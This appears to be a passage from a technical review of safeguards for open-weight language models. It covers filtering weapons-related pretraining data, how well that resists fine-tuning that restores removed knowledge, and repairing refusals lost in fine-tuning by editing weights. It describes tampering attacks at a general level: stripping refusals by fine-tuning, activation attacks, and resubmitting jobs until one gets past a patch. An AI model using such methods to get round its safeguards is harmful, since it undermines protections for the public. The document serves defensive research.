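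The team first had to fix the test. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the WMDP biosecurity questions, compared with 25% for guessing, and three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question text. The team removed those 405. They also used a fill-in version, in which the model never sees the four options together and the team checks which one it assigns the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on this version too.

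| Pretraining data | Biosecurity, multiple choice | Biosecurity, fill-in | MMLU | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

On the fill-in questions, the filtered models did little or no better than guessing. On multiple choice, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, so it is only approximately true that they lack the knowledge. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test and may be due to chance, since each version was trained only once. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the project, describes the team's surprise that discarding so much text did so little harm, and concludes that filtering too little is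 probably a more common mistake than filtering too much.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had a similar but weaker result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and preserved useful abilities.

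### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

To test whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge, O'Brien's team trained the models on the 24,453 papers that WMDP's creators had collected on the target subjects. The test was demanding because the exam questions came from the same papers. The attack made two passes through the papers, a total of 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. The team ran it four times, twice changing all the weights and twice using LoRA.

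The filtered models learned some of the material but still scored below the unfiltered model at the end. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues had also treated the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful material. The treated model returned to its original score after a little tampering. They conclude that filtering resists fine-tuning more than ten times as long as the best post-training methods.

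Filtering delays attempts to teach the model the missing knowledge through fine-tuning. EleutherAI deliberately calls this "resistance" rather than "robustness", because it doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data. It hopes resistance will be enough against people who have little data.

The result was clearer when the team fine-tuned the models on harmless text from Wikipedia. The filtered models' biosecurity scores did not change, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This is reassuring for the hospital that fine-tunes a model in good faith, since its records are unlikely to teach the model about weapons. But fine-tuning could still remove the model's refusals on every subject that the filter left in.

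An attack that manipulates the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing its weights, worked better than O'Brien's team expected. It raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions but not on fill-in questions. The team suspects that the attack brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, which would explain the difference, but they did not test this. Filtering alone was also weaker than circuit breaking when the prompt included 16 sample questions with answers. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking resisted both attacks better.

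The team also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had another language model rewrite the biosecurity papers with errors, and mixed the results into the final phase of training. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the models' benchmark scores. Since false documents shouldn't teach correct facts, the team suspects that the biology-related text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. A higher score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything dangerous, which matters for interpreting later attacks on the filtered models.

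### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering the pretraining data doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user pastes in or a search tool retrieves. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biosecurity papers and asked models each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. Without the abstract, the filtered models did little better than guessing, but with it they did almost as well as the unfiltered model.

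The test gives the model the right passage, with nothing misleading around it. In practice, someone has to find that passage, and a model that knows nothing about a field may be bad at searching it. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search for answers in their own field better than novices, and that the same may be true of language models. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

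*Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that if dangerous information is easy to find, a model that supplies it adds little, because a person could find it without the model. This seems right for a chatbot that repeats what is on a page. It is less convincing for an agent that can read hundreds of papers, combine them and help with a plan over many days, because much of that help comes from general skills that filtering is designed to preserve.

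Circuit breaking covered this gap at first, since filtered models that used it failed to answer the questions even when given the abstract. But no model that the team tested withstood being fine-tuned and then asked the questions with the abstract supplied. Casper and colleagues conclude that no existing safeguard against supplied information also resists tampering.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using sensitive knowledge in documents it is given, which could be useful in a closed model. EleutherAI suggests that a provider could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge only for users it trusts. If the weights are public, however, anyone can give the model such documents.

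### Models that compute the same function but learn at different speeds

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) challenges the premise that teaching a model the omitted knowledge is slow. It argues that what a model knows at release does not determine how quickly it can learn.

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, and its output is a × b. With weights (1, 1) the output is 1. With weights (10, 0.1) it is also 1, so nobody could tell the two models apart by running them. Now train each one to raise its output. A gradient step of size η changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the output, which means that a increases by ηb and b increases by ηa. For a small step, the output changes by approximately

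η(a² + b²)

The output increases by 2η for the first model and about 100η for the second. If η is 0.001, the first model's output goes from 1 to about 1.002 and the second's to about 1.1. The second model learns fifty times as fast from the same lesson, although both compute the same thing.

Real networks also contain weights that can be rescaled against each other without changing any output. Suppose someone guarantees that a filtered model will need a minimum number of training steps to learn a subject, based only on the information in the model. That guarantee must also hold for every rescaled version, including the one that learns fastest.

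Rosati and colleagues also show that a model can contain no information about a task and still learn it in one step. Suppose the input x is either 1 or −1, the right answer is x itself, and the model outputs a × x. At release a is 0, so the output is always 0 whatever the input. The loss is ½(a − 1)², whose slope at a = 0 is −1. One gradient descent step of size 1 takes a to 1, which makes the model always right. Learning is this fast because the input already contains what the task requires. A language model's general knowledge of biology might similarly help it learn a filtered subject, though it would not make learning nearly this easy.

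To test the idea on real models, the team took the strongly filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien's team published. They rescaled the filtered model, which required no data or training and left its outputs unchanged. They then trained the models for 293 updates on 1,173 of the WMDP biosecurity questions and held out 100. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs and the median number of updates needed to reach 60% on the training questions.

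| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions disappeared. The slowed unfiltered model had seen all the dangerous material, and its outputs at release were the same as before, yet it learned more slowly than the filtered model and finished below it on the held-out questions. Slow learning is therefore not good evidence that a model lacks knowledge.

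Rosati and colleagues write that the original resistance results "are simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model", which is a stronger claim than their experiment supports. The held-out questions are the better measure, since a model can do well on training questions partly by memorizing them. On the held-out questions, rescaling closed a little under 9 of the almost 15 points between the two models, leaving a gap of 6. It is hard to tell whether the remaining gap is real, because there were only 100 questions and runs varied by about 5 points.

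The training was also much shorter than the original attack, with 293 updates of four questions each instead of about 10,000 steps of 16 passages from scientific papers. It could show that the filtered model can start learning as quickly as the unfiltered one, but not whether the gap that O'Brien's team measured after long training would also disappear. Rosati's team used plain gradient descent and notes that other training methods, which are more common for language models, need a separate analysis. The team also did not report the effect of rescaling the unfiltered model to learn faster, so part of the gap might reopen if both models were rescaled.

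Some of the improvement may also come from learning shortcuts, because Rosati's team used the full WMDP set, including the 405 questions that models can answer without reading them. Familiarity with the multiple-choice format probably explains little of the improvement, because when O'Brien's team gave a filtered model about 99,000 multiple-choice documents on other subjects, its biosecurity score rose by only 2 points.

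Even with these reservations, the result weakens the original claim. O'Brien's team counted a filtered model as resistant if it stayed below the unfiltered model after tampering. The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full set of questions without any fine-tuning, and the rescaled filtered model reached 54.0% on the held-out questions in 293 updates. The comparison is rough because the question sets differ, but it suggests that the filtered model may have quickly stopped meeting the team's standard for resistance.

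O'Brien and colleagues had allowed for such a finding. In their paper, published at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, they list the narrow range of models and experimental settings as the main limitation, and in the longer 2025 version they warn that other attacks would probably bring out more than theirs did. EleutherAI had also invited others to look for situations in which filtering was less resistant. Rosati and colleagues are also more cautious in their discussion section, where they present the result as a limit on what removing information can guarantee and accept that filtering may still slow an attack in practice.

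### How much teaching a filtered model needs

Other experiments also suggest that teaching a model something new can be quick. Rosati and colleagues trained a very small language model to sort news articles by topic, then used an unlearning method to remove its ability on two of the topics. The model needed about 252 training updates to relearn them. A copy that had only general pretraining, and had never been taught to sort the articles, learned those topics in about 75. The argument for filtering would lead us to expect the opposite. But the two copies also differed in how well they handled the other topics. And sorting news is easy for a model trained on a lot of ordinary text, so the result may not hold for detailed technical knowledge.

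Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured more directly how much teaching a filtered model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They pretrained models of up to about one billion weights on educational web pages, leaving out the pages with the most medical content (20% of the text). Then they fine-tuned the models on biomedical papers and counted how many tokens the models needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

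The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens, the length of about 16 papers at the roughly 6,000 tokens per paper in the collection that O'Brien's team used. This is far fewer than the 300 million tokens resisted in the other study, but the two studies measured different things. A model gets better at predicting medical text as soon as it picks up the vocabulary and style, whereas the WMDP questions require particular facts. The models also differed in size. Even so, the result shows that the 300-million-token finding applies to one test and one set of models, not to filtering in general.

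Glarou and Jaggi then added a second defense. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical pages, which made the model worse at predicting them. The largest model now needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as without these steps but still only about 340 papers' worth of text. The smallest model, with 113 million weights, needed only three times as many. The advantage grew with model size, although the team used a gentler setting for the largest model. General text prediction was almost unaffected, but the model lost more on biology questions than it had from filtering alone, which is a drawback for a developer who wants it to keep its knowledge of biology.

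A more precise filter leaves a model knowing less about the filtered subject, but may not make it much slower to learn that subject later. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens, where other teams had removed whole documents. Models can learn from fragments, as GPT-2, an early language model, did when it picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in English pages. A filter that works on whole documents has to discard many good pages to catch such fragments. With token filtering, a model of 1.8 billion weights predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the equivalent figure was about a thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, filtered models scored close to guessing.

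However, when Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned a token-filtered model of about one billion weights, it caught up after 230,000 tokens, only about twice as many as with document filtering. The model knew much less at release, but this caused only a fairly small delay. This agrees with the general point by Rosati's team that what a model knows and how fast it learns are separate properties. Rathi and Radford did find token filtering about ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method, so *Deep Ignorance* is not the only evidence that filtering has an advantage over post-training methods.

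### What the attacker has to pay

The attack by O'Brien's team took about 17 hours on two graphics cards. At a few dollars an hour to rent each card, that costs roughly a hundred dollars. Casper's team, which includes several of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, suggested a figure not far below that, tens of dollars, for thousands of steps. O'Brien's team writes that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

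They think data may be the real obstacle. They say creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and collecting good training material on a truly dangerous subject might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. They admit that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset relates to the damage it can do. The WMDP figure is a loose guide because it includes writing and checking an exam, which an attacker doesn't need. The papers themselves were already published, but the most dangerous practical knowledge may not be in published papers, and someone without training would have trouble telling good material from bad.

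Filtering is most useful against people who lack expertise in the filtered subjects. They can remove a model's refusals without knowing any biology or chemistry, but this does not supply the missing facts. Filtering therefore defeats the easiest and most common kind of tampering on the subjects it covers. It protects much less against an expert who retrains the model on a collection of papers, or against anyone who downloads the retrained copy if the expert publishes it.

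*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists filtering among the most durable defenses for open models but advises developers not to rely on it alone. The ranking is fair relative to post-training methods, but the absolute duration of the protection is much less certain than readers might infer from the figure of 10,000 steps.

### Which subjects a filter can cover

Casper and colleagues find that filtering pretraining data can build durable safeguards into a model when it removes an entire area of science or engineering, but not when it removes toxic text, examples of harmful behavior or a narrow scientific topic.

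O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had pretrained on data filtered for harmful content in general, and found that these were not consistently harder to tamper with than unfiltered ones. They suspect this is because attitudes such as rudeness, or willingness to go along with a harmful request, require no precise knowledge, so a model can pick them up from many kinds of ordinary text or from a few examples. The facts needed for a technical task are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so removing those documents makes a difference. The team presents this explanation as speculation, but it fits the results so far.

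Some researchers have worried that filtering could backfire, because a model may need to understand a harmful subject to refuse it. This seems not to be a problem for technical knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and found that the models with token filtering learned to refuse better than the unfiltered model.

Narrow topics are harder to leave out because a model may infer the missing part from the remaining data. Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA sequences, is an example. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Evo 2's internal representations predicted the virulence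 of influenza viruses 77% better than those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and infers that the model had probably acquired the knowledge anyway. Llama is a general text model, so this is a low standard of comparison, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a model lacks whatever knowledge its developer removed from the training data.

A filter can also fail for reasons that nobody outside the company can identify. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues report that the filtering was ineffective. They suspect that implementation details matter, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to do it. Larger models may also learn more from whatever a filter misses, although Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, up to 1.8 billion weights. A developer may discover that a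 filter was too weak only after a long training run, and then has to train the model again.

Of the abilities that worry developers most, hacking is the hardest to filter out. Breaking into a system and securing it take largely the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit one ability without the other. Anthropic raises the same problem for GRAM, its experimental method for controlling access to such dual-use abilities, saying that some might be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. A developer who removed everything about how software vulnerabilities work would probably also make the model worse at finding and fixing them.

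## Repairing a fine-tuned model by editing or merging its weights

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model to write discharge notes and finds that it refuses fewer harmful requests than the original. The hospital could discard the model and train again, but repairing the existing weights is meant to take fewer resources. Let θ₀ be the weights of the original safety-trained model and Δ the change from fine-tuning, so that the fine-tuned model is θ₀ + Δ. Setting Δ to zero would restore the safeguards but also erase what the model learned about the task. A repair has to restore the refusals while preserving the model's ability to write discharge notes.

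The owner can try to repair a fine-tuned model by adding a correction to its weights, confining the weight change from fine-tuning (Δ) to directions that seem safe, removing or disturbing the weights behind harmful answers, or training the model briefly on safe examples.

### Adding back a safety vector

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco and colleagues showed that the difference between two copies of a model can work like a portable ability. Adding the difference to a third copy strengthens the ability, and subtracting it weakens the ability. RESTA, which Bhardwaj, Do and Poria published in 2024, applies this idea to safety. The developer compares an aligned copy of the model with an unsafe one and adds the difference to the fine-tuned model:

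v = θ_aligned − θ_unsafe

θ_repaired = θ₀ + Δ + λv

Here v is the safety vector and λ sets the strength of the repair. The fine-tuned model needs no further training, and v can be reused for every model derived from the same original.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the first serving the task and the second carrying safety. Fine-tuning moves them by (3, −1), and the safety vector is (0, 2). Adding half of the safety vector gives

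(3, −1) + ½(0, 2) = (3, 0)

The task keeps its whole gain and safety is back where it started.

Now suppose the task needs the second weight too, and that performance depends on the first weight minus the second. Fine-tuning raised performance by 3 − (−1) = 4, but after the repair the gain is only 3 − 0 = 3, a quarter less, even though the safety vector did not change the first weight. A gentler repair that uses a quarter of the vector leaves the weights at (3, −0.5), which preserves 3.5 of the original gain of 4 but leaves half of the safety damage in place.

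The vector may also change more than safety, since an unsafe copy usually differs from an aligned one in other ways too. If v were (−1, 2), adding half of it would give (2.5, 0), and the task would suffer even if it needed only the first weight. Adding a fixed fraction of the vector may also be too little to restore safety. If heavier fine-tuning had moved safety by −4, adding half of (0, 2) would leave it at −3.

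Impurity seems to be a serious problem in practice. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to sort questions from Yahoo Answers by topic, with harmful examples mixed into the training data. The model then refused only 4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. RESTA raised this to 33% but cut the model's sorting accuracy from 63% to 25%.

LSSF tries to purify the vector. The developer runs the aligned model on 128 harmful requests paired with refusals and records the outputs of each layer. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to rank directions by how much of the variation they account for, then gives the main directions in those outputs. If the columns of U are the first r directions, the repair is

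θ_repaired = θ₀ + Δ + αPv, with P = UUᵀ

where P discards whatever part of v lies outside those directions. In the two-weight example, it would turn (−1, 2) into (0, 2). LSSF chooses r separately for each layer, because layers differ in how widely they spread safety information, and it gives the strongest directions extra weight. On the Yahoo task it raised refusals to 100% and left accuracy at 64%. The pattern was similar when the team changed all the weights of the same model by training on Chinese medical dialogues. LSSF raised refusals from 11% to 99%, and BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for overlap with reference answers, went from 0.44 to 0.42. RESTA reduced it to 0.18.

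Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, work on both the purity of the vector and its dose. They produce the unsafe copy by training a linear approximation of the model,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_aligned) + (θ − θ_aligned) · ∇f(x; θ_aligned)

because earlier research had found that changes learned this way interfere less with one another when added together. They then scale the resulting vector to the size of the fine-tuning update:

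α = β‖Δ‖ / ‖v‖

With the default β of 0.1, the correction is a tenth as long as the update, measured from the pretrained model. Finally, layer i receives αe^(−sᵢ)vᵢ, where sᵢ grows with the overlap between the main directions of the safety vector and those of the task update. Layers where the repair would interfere with the task therefore receive a smaller correction.

The team tested EnchTable on models that other people had published on Hugging Face, a situation close to that of anyone who downloads a derivative. The repair cut the share of harmful requests that Code-LLaMA3-8B answered unsafely from 80.2% to 1.9%, while the model's average score on programming tests fell from 67.4% to 64.4%. On a biomedical model that had lost little safety, RESTA raised the unsafe share from 8.3% to 23.3%, whereas EnchTable lowered it to 0.2%. EnchTable seems to need both its scaling and its linear approximation.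 In a version that edits only the attention layers, the unsafe share was 80.6% without the scaling, 63.7% without the linear approximation, and 2.9% with both.

Adding too much of the safety vector can make a model less safe. When Wu and colleagues raised β above about 0.12, the unsafe share began to rise again. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) got a worse result in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, which introduces the SafeTune library. Adding a full-strength safety vector to the clinical assistant that had lost refusals in fine-tuning cut its refusal rate further, from 57.5% to 13.5%, and its score on four-option medical questions to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The two-weight example can't reproduce this, because in it adding more of the vector always adds safety. The arithmetic is an approximation that holds only for small changes,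 and a large enough correction breaks the model.

### Confining, pruning or disturbing the update

Safe LoRA, published by Hsu and colleagues in 2024, adds nothing to the weights. For each layer it takes the difference V between the weights of an aligned and an unaligned model and builds the projection

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

It then replaces the layer's update ΔW with PΔW, but only if the two differ by more than a set threshold. This relies on the assumption that it is safe to move the model in the directions in which safety training moved it. An ideal projection would turn (3, −1) into (3, 0), as the safety vector did, and a task that needed the second weight would again lose a quarter of its gain.

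Safe LoRA works best on models fine-tuned with LoRA. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct for programming with LoRA, Safe LoRA reduced unsafe answers from 27.3% to 2.7%, and programming accuracy fell only from 60.1% to 58.6%. RESTA did not help the same model. But on MAmmoTH2-8B-Plus, a mathematics model that its developers had trained on ten million examples, Safe LoRA raised the share of unsafe answers from 47.1% to 57.6% and cut accuracy from 59.7% to 3.0%. A large update contains so much of what the model learned about the task that discarding the wrong directions can destroy its ability to do the task.

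Antidote (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) removes individual weights. It runs the fine-tuned model on harmful examples and scores each weight by

|wᵢⱼ| · ‖xⱼ‖

where xⱼ collects the activations that reach the weight. A high score means that the weight contributes a lot when the model produces harmful text. Antidote sets the highest-scoring weights to zero:

w_repaired = (1 − m) ⊙ w

with m equal to 1 for those weights and 0 for the rest. The owner doesn't need to know how the fine-tuning was done, and doesn't need an unsafe copy for comparison. The risk is that a weight which matters for harmful text may matter for ordinary text as well.

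Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that adding random noise to the weights of a model trained on harmful data was enough to recover it from harmful behavior. Perhaps behavior learned from a few examples is more fragile than behavior learned in long training. The noise also reduced performance on the task, so *Panacea* instead optimizes a perturbation ε, roughly to make the loss on harmful answers high while keeping the loss on the task low. The repaired weights are w + ε. Averaged over their tests, this lowered harmful scores by up to 21.2% and preserved performance on the task.

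Panacea applies its perturbation after fine-tuning but computes it during fine-tuning, with several extra calculations at each training step. When *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared several defenses on a model with seven billion weights, Panacea added 33.8 hours of GPU time to a 14.5-hour fine-tuning run. Because the method has to run during fine-tuning, someone who has only the finished model can't easily use it.

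### Retraining, and training the repair in advance

The most obvious repair is to teach the model to refuse again. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to a single example, a harmful request x with a refusal y, and looks for a small change δ that minimizes

−log p(y | x; θ₀ + Δ + δ)

This is the same loss as in ordinary fine-tuning. It might work with so little data because fine-tuned models still represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests, as Cao and colleagues found. The example may only have to make the model use that information to refuse again.

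*TRACE* (Li, He et al., 2026) tested one-shot patching on models deliberately fine-tuned on harmful data. Patching took about 15 seconds per model. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave safe answers to 18% of harmful requests, and the patch restored this to 100%. After training on 1,000 examples from another dataset, the patch raised the safe-answer rate only from 11% to 13%. The patch also badly damaged one model fine-tuned on harmless data, reducing its accuracy at writing database queries from 81% to 19%.

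TRACE, their own method, trains the repair before the damage happens. It is meant for a fine-tuning service, where the provider can't predict how far each customer will push the model. The provider simulates a customer's training and improves a patch φ at every stage of it:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇L(θₜ₋₁; harmful answers and ordinary tasks)

φₜ = φₜ₋₁ − η′∇L(θₜ + φₜ₋₁; refusals and ordinary tasks)

TRACE prepares a patch, a LoRA add-on that the provider applies later, by repeating two steps. The first simulates an attack that makes the model slightly worse. The second freezes that model and adjusts the patch until the two together refuse harmful requests and still do ordinary tasks. Each repetition trains the patch on a more damaged version of the model. TAR, the hardening method, also simulates attacks, but it uses them to change the weights that others receive.

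The simulated sequence was essential. A patch trained only on the original model made a damaged model respond safely to 16.0% of harmful requests, and one trained only on the final simulated state to 9.0%, compared with 100% for the full method. Without ordinary tasks in its training, the patch made the model repeat the same tokens over and over. Preparing a patch took about 21 minutes, and applying it to a customer's model took 0.41 seconds. When the team extended the harmful training from five passes through the data to thirty, at least 98.7% of the patched model's answers were still safe.

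Q-realign repairs a model during quantization, a step that many owners carry out anyway to make a model smaller and faster by storing its numbers less precisely. Tan and colleagues first train a probe for each layer of the original aligned model, which separates harmful from harmless requests by the sign of a·h + b, where h is the layer's activations. Then they quantize the fine-tuned model, choosing the rounding settings to minimize

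(1 − y)‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖² + yλ log(1 + exp(−(a·ĥ + b)))

The hats mark quantized values, and y is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The first term applies only to harmless requests and keeps the layer's output close to what it was, while the second applies only to harmful requests and pushes the activations back to the harmful side of the probe. The method needs harmful requests but no written refusals, and it repaired a model with seven billion weights in about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

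### What the tests show

The table gives results from four teams' tests. For three of the teams, the harm column shows the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer or no refusal, and the last column shows accuracy on the task itself. For Tan and colleagues, the harm column shows a harmful score from 0 to 100, and the last column shows accuracy on the general exam MMLU.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Repair | Harm, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
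|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, question topics with harmful examples (Zhou and colleagues) | RESTA | 96 → 67 | 63% → 25% |
| | LSSF | 96 → 0 | 63% → 64% |
| Code-LLaMA3-8B, programming (Wu and colleagues) | Safe LoRA | 80.2 → 4.8 | 67.4% → 53.7% |
| | RESTA | 80.2 → 2.0 | 67.4% → 61.6% |
| | EnchTable | 80.2 → 1.9 | 67.4% → 64.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca with 10% harmful examples (Tan and colleagues) | Safe LoRA | 44.2 → 34.0 | 48.3% → 46.8% |
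| | Panacea | 44.2 → 21.4 | 48.3% → 48.0% |
| | Q-realign | 44.2 → 8.7 | 48.3% → 47.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics with harmful examples (Li and colleagues) | EnchTable | 88 → 78 | 40% → 43% |
| | RESTA | 88 → 79 | 40% → 43% |
| | One-shot patching | 88 → 67 | 40% → 40% |
| | Safe LoRA | 88 → 8 | 40% → 33% |
| | SafeDelta | 88 → 2 | 40% → 2% |
| | TRACE | 88 → 0 | 40% → 40% |

In each test, the best-performing method was the one that the people running the test had just invented. The same method can also perform very differently from one test to another. EnchTable nearly eliminated unsafe answers from the programming model but hardly helped the mathematics model. Two of EnchTable's developers also worked on TRACE, so a careless reimplementation is unlikely to explain the difference.

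The kind of damage better explains the difference. The programming model had lost its safeguards through ordinary training data, whereas Li's team had trained theirs on harmful answers for five passes, changing all the weights. RESTA's results on purely harmful data fit the idea that a correction of fixed strength can be too weak. On Llama, it raised safe answers from 18% to 99% after training on 100 harmful examples, but only from 10% to 15% after training on 500 from a different set. Increasing the strength did not solve the problem for a provider that has to use one setting for every customer. As Li and colleagues increased RESTA's strength, safe answers from a maliciously trained model rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, but the score of an honest customer's model on summarizing dialogues fell from 50.4% to 6.3%.

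The results for SafeDelta, a 2025 projection method that suppresses the parts of an update that seem to threaten safety, show why both columns matter. The method made the mathematics model safe but left it nearly unable to do mathematics.

TRACE's results are impressive but depend on which model judges the answers. On one harmful dataset, the safety classifiers that Li and colleagues used for their main results rated at most 10% of the undefended models' answers safe. GPT-5.6-Luna counted 58% of undefended answers as refusals after training on the same dataset, and refusals should be safe. By GPT-5.6-Luna's scores, TRACE raised refusals to 96% and lowered average harmfulness from 0.17 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is still a good repair, but there was much less damage to repair than the classifiers' ratings suggested.

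Li and colleagues also exclude customers who submit many fine-tuning jobs until one gets past the patch, arguing that this would cost too much. This seems optimistic, since the attack by Qi and colleagues cost less than $0.20, and a customer could afford many attempts at that price.

### SafeTune's comparison on equal terms

SafeTune removes some of these differences. Seth and colleagues reimplemented repair methods alongside other kinds of defenses, fine-tuned every model with the same recipe (one pass of LoRA over harmless data) and scored them all on the same seven sets of harmful requests. Fine-tuning lowered the average refusal rate in 15 of 16 combinations of model and data, by amounts ranging from almost nothing for mathematics to 64.5 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B trained on code.

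The next table shows average refusal rates for four of these combinations. "Safety vector" simply adds a vector to the model's weights, as in RESTA's formula, after deriving it by making a copy of the model safer. NPO, the unlearning method, trains the fine-tuned model away from a set of harmful answers. SafeGrad repeats the fine-tuning from the original model and removes the parts of each training step that conflict with safety, so only someone who still has the training data can use it.

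| Model and data | Original | Fine-tuned | Safety vector | NPO | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 82.8% | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 98.6% | 95.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 99.1% | 89.0% |

The safety vector takes seconds to apply, which makes it a good option when the damage is mild. After heavier damage, it recovers much of the lost safety but leaves the model less safe than it was before fine-tuning. Further training recovers more but can take hours. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the fine-tuned and repaired models is far too large to be noise.

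Several repaired models refuse more than the original did, which could be an improvement or could mean that they now refuse indiscriminately. Seth and colleagues warn that the average doesn't distinguish these cases, so they score refusals of harmless but alarming questions separately. The same concern applies to TRACE because it teaches one stock refusal for every harmful request, and the TRACE paper leaves excessive refusal to future work. A hospital would want to check for this before using either method, since emergency department staff need an assistant that will discuss overdoses.

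SafeTune also tests what the model can still do. On the mathematics and law tasks, several defenses increased refusals without lowering the task score. SCRUB, another method in the library, reduced the mathematics score to zero, which a safety test alone would not have shown.

The clinical assistant is perhaps the most realistic example of repair after good-faith fine-tuning. Plain vector addition, with its strength carefully tuned, raised refusals on one benchmark from 57.5% to 72.0% and lowered accuracy on medical questions from 50.6% to 50.0%. SafeMerge, which blends in safer weights only in the layers that have drifted from the safety directions, reached the same refusal rate with an accuracy of 53.1%. RESTA raised refusals to only 60.0% and lost four points of accuracy. The best repairs recovered about half of the lost refusals in less than five seconds.

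### Can safety be separated from the task?

All these methods rely to some extent on the assumption in the two-weight example that safety and the task occupy different directions. Zhou and colleagues tested this assumption by giving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training, which raised its refusal rate on AdvBench from 87% to 98% but lowered its score on a test of following detailed instructions from 81.7% to 35.0%. They then took the difference between the two models' weights, kept only the part that lay in their safety directions, and added it to the original model. The resulting model also refused 98% of the time but scored 81.9% on the instruction test, so the damage must have come mostly from the part they discarded.

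However, Seth and colleagues cite *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe and colleagues, 2025), which found that changes affecting safety can't be separated in this way from changes affecting ability. The two results may be compatible. A repair needs only a correction that restores refusals and happens not to affect performance on the task at hand, and Zhou's team found such corrections for several tasks. This doesn't imply that a separate safety region exists for every task, so an owner can't assume that a repair that preserved one model's abilities will preserve another's.

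How well a repair works probably also depends on which safety behaviors it has to restore. Refusing a plainly harmful request is a simple behavior that a small correction may be enough to restore. Judging an ambiguous request takes the same understanding of context as the model's ordinary work, so it is likely to be harder to restore separately. Li and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE doesn't rebuild this judgment.

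### Several rounds of damage and repair

Different people may modify a model on a sharing site, one after another. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained away the safeguards of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then retrained them, repeating this for five rounds. Each repair made the model much safer than it had been just before, but the repaired models became gradually less safe from one round to the next, and general ability declined modestly. The training that removed the safeguards also became less effective, so the model seemed to settle between its safe and unsafe states. Zhang and colleagues expect it to stabilize eventually but did not run enough rounds to confirm this.

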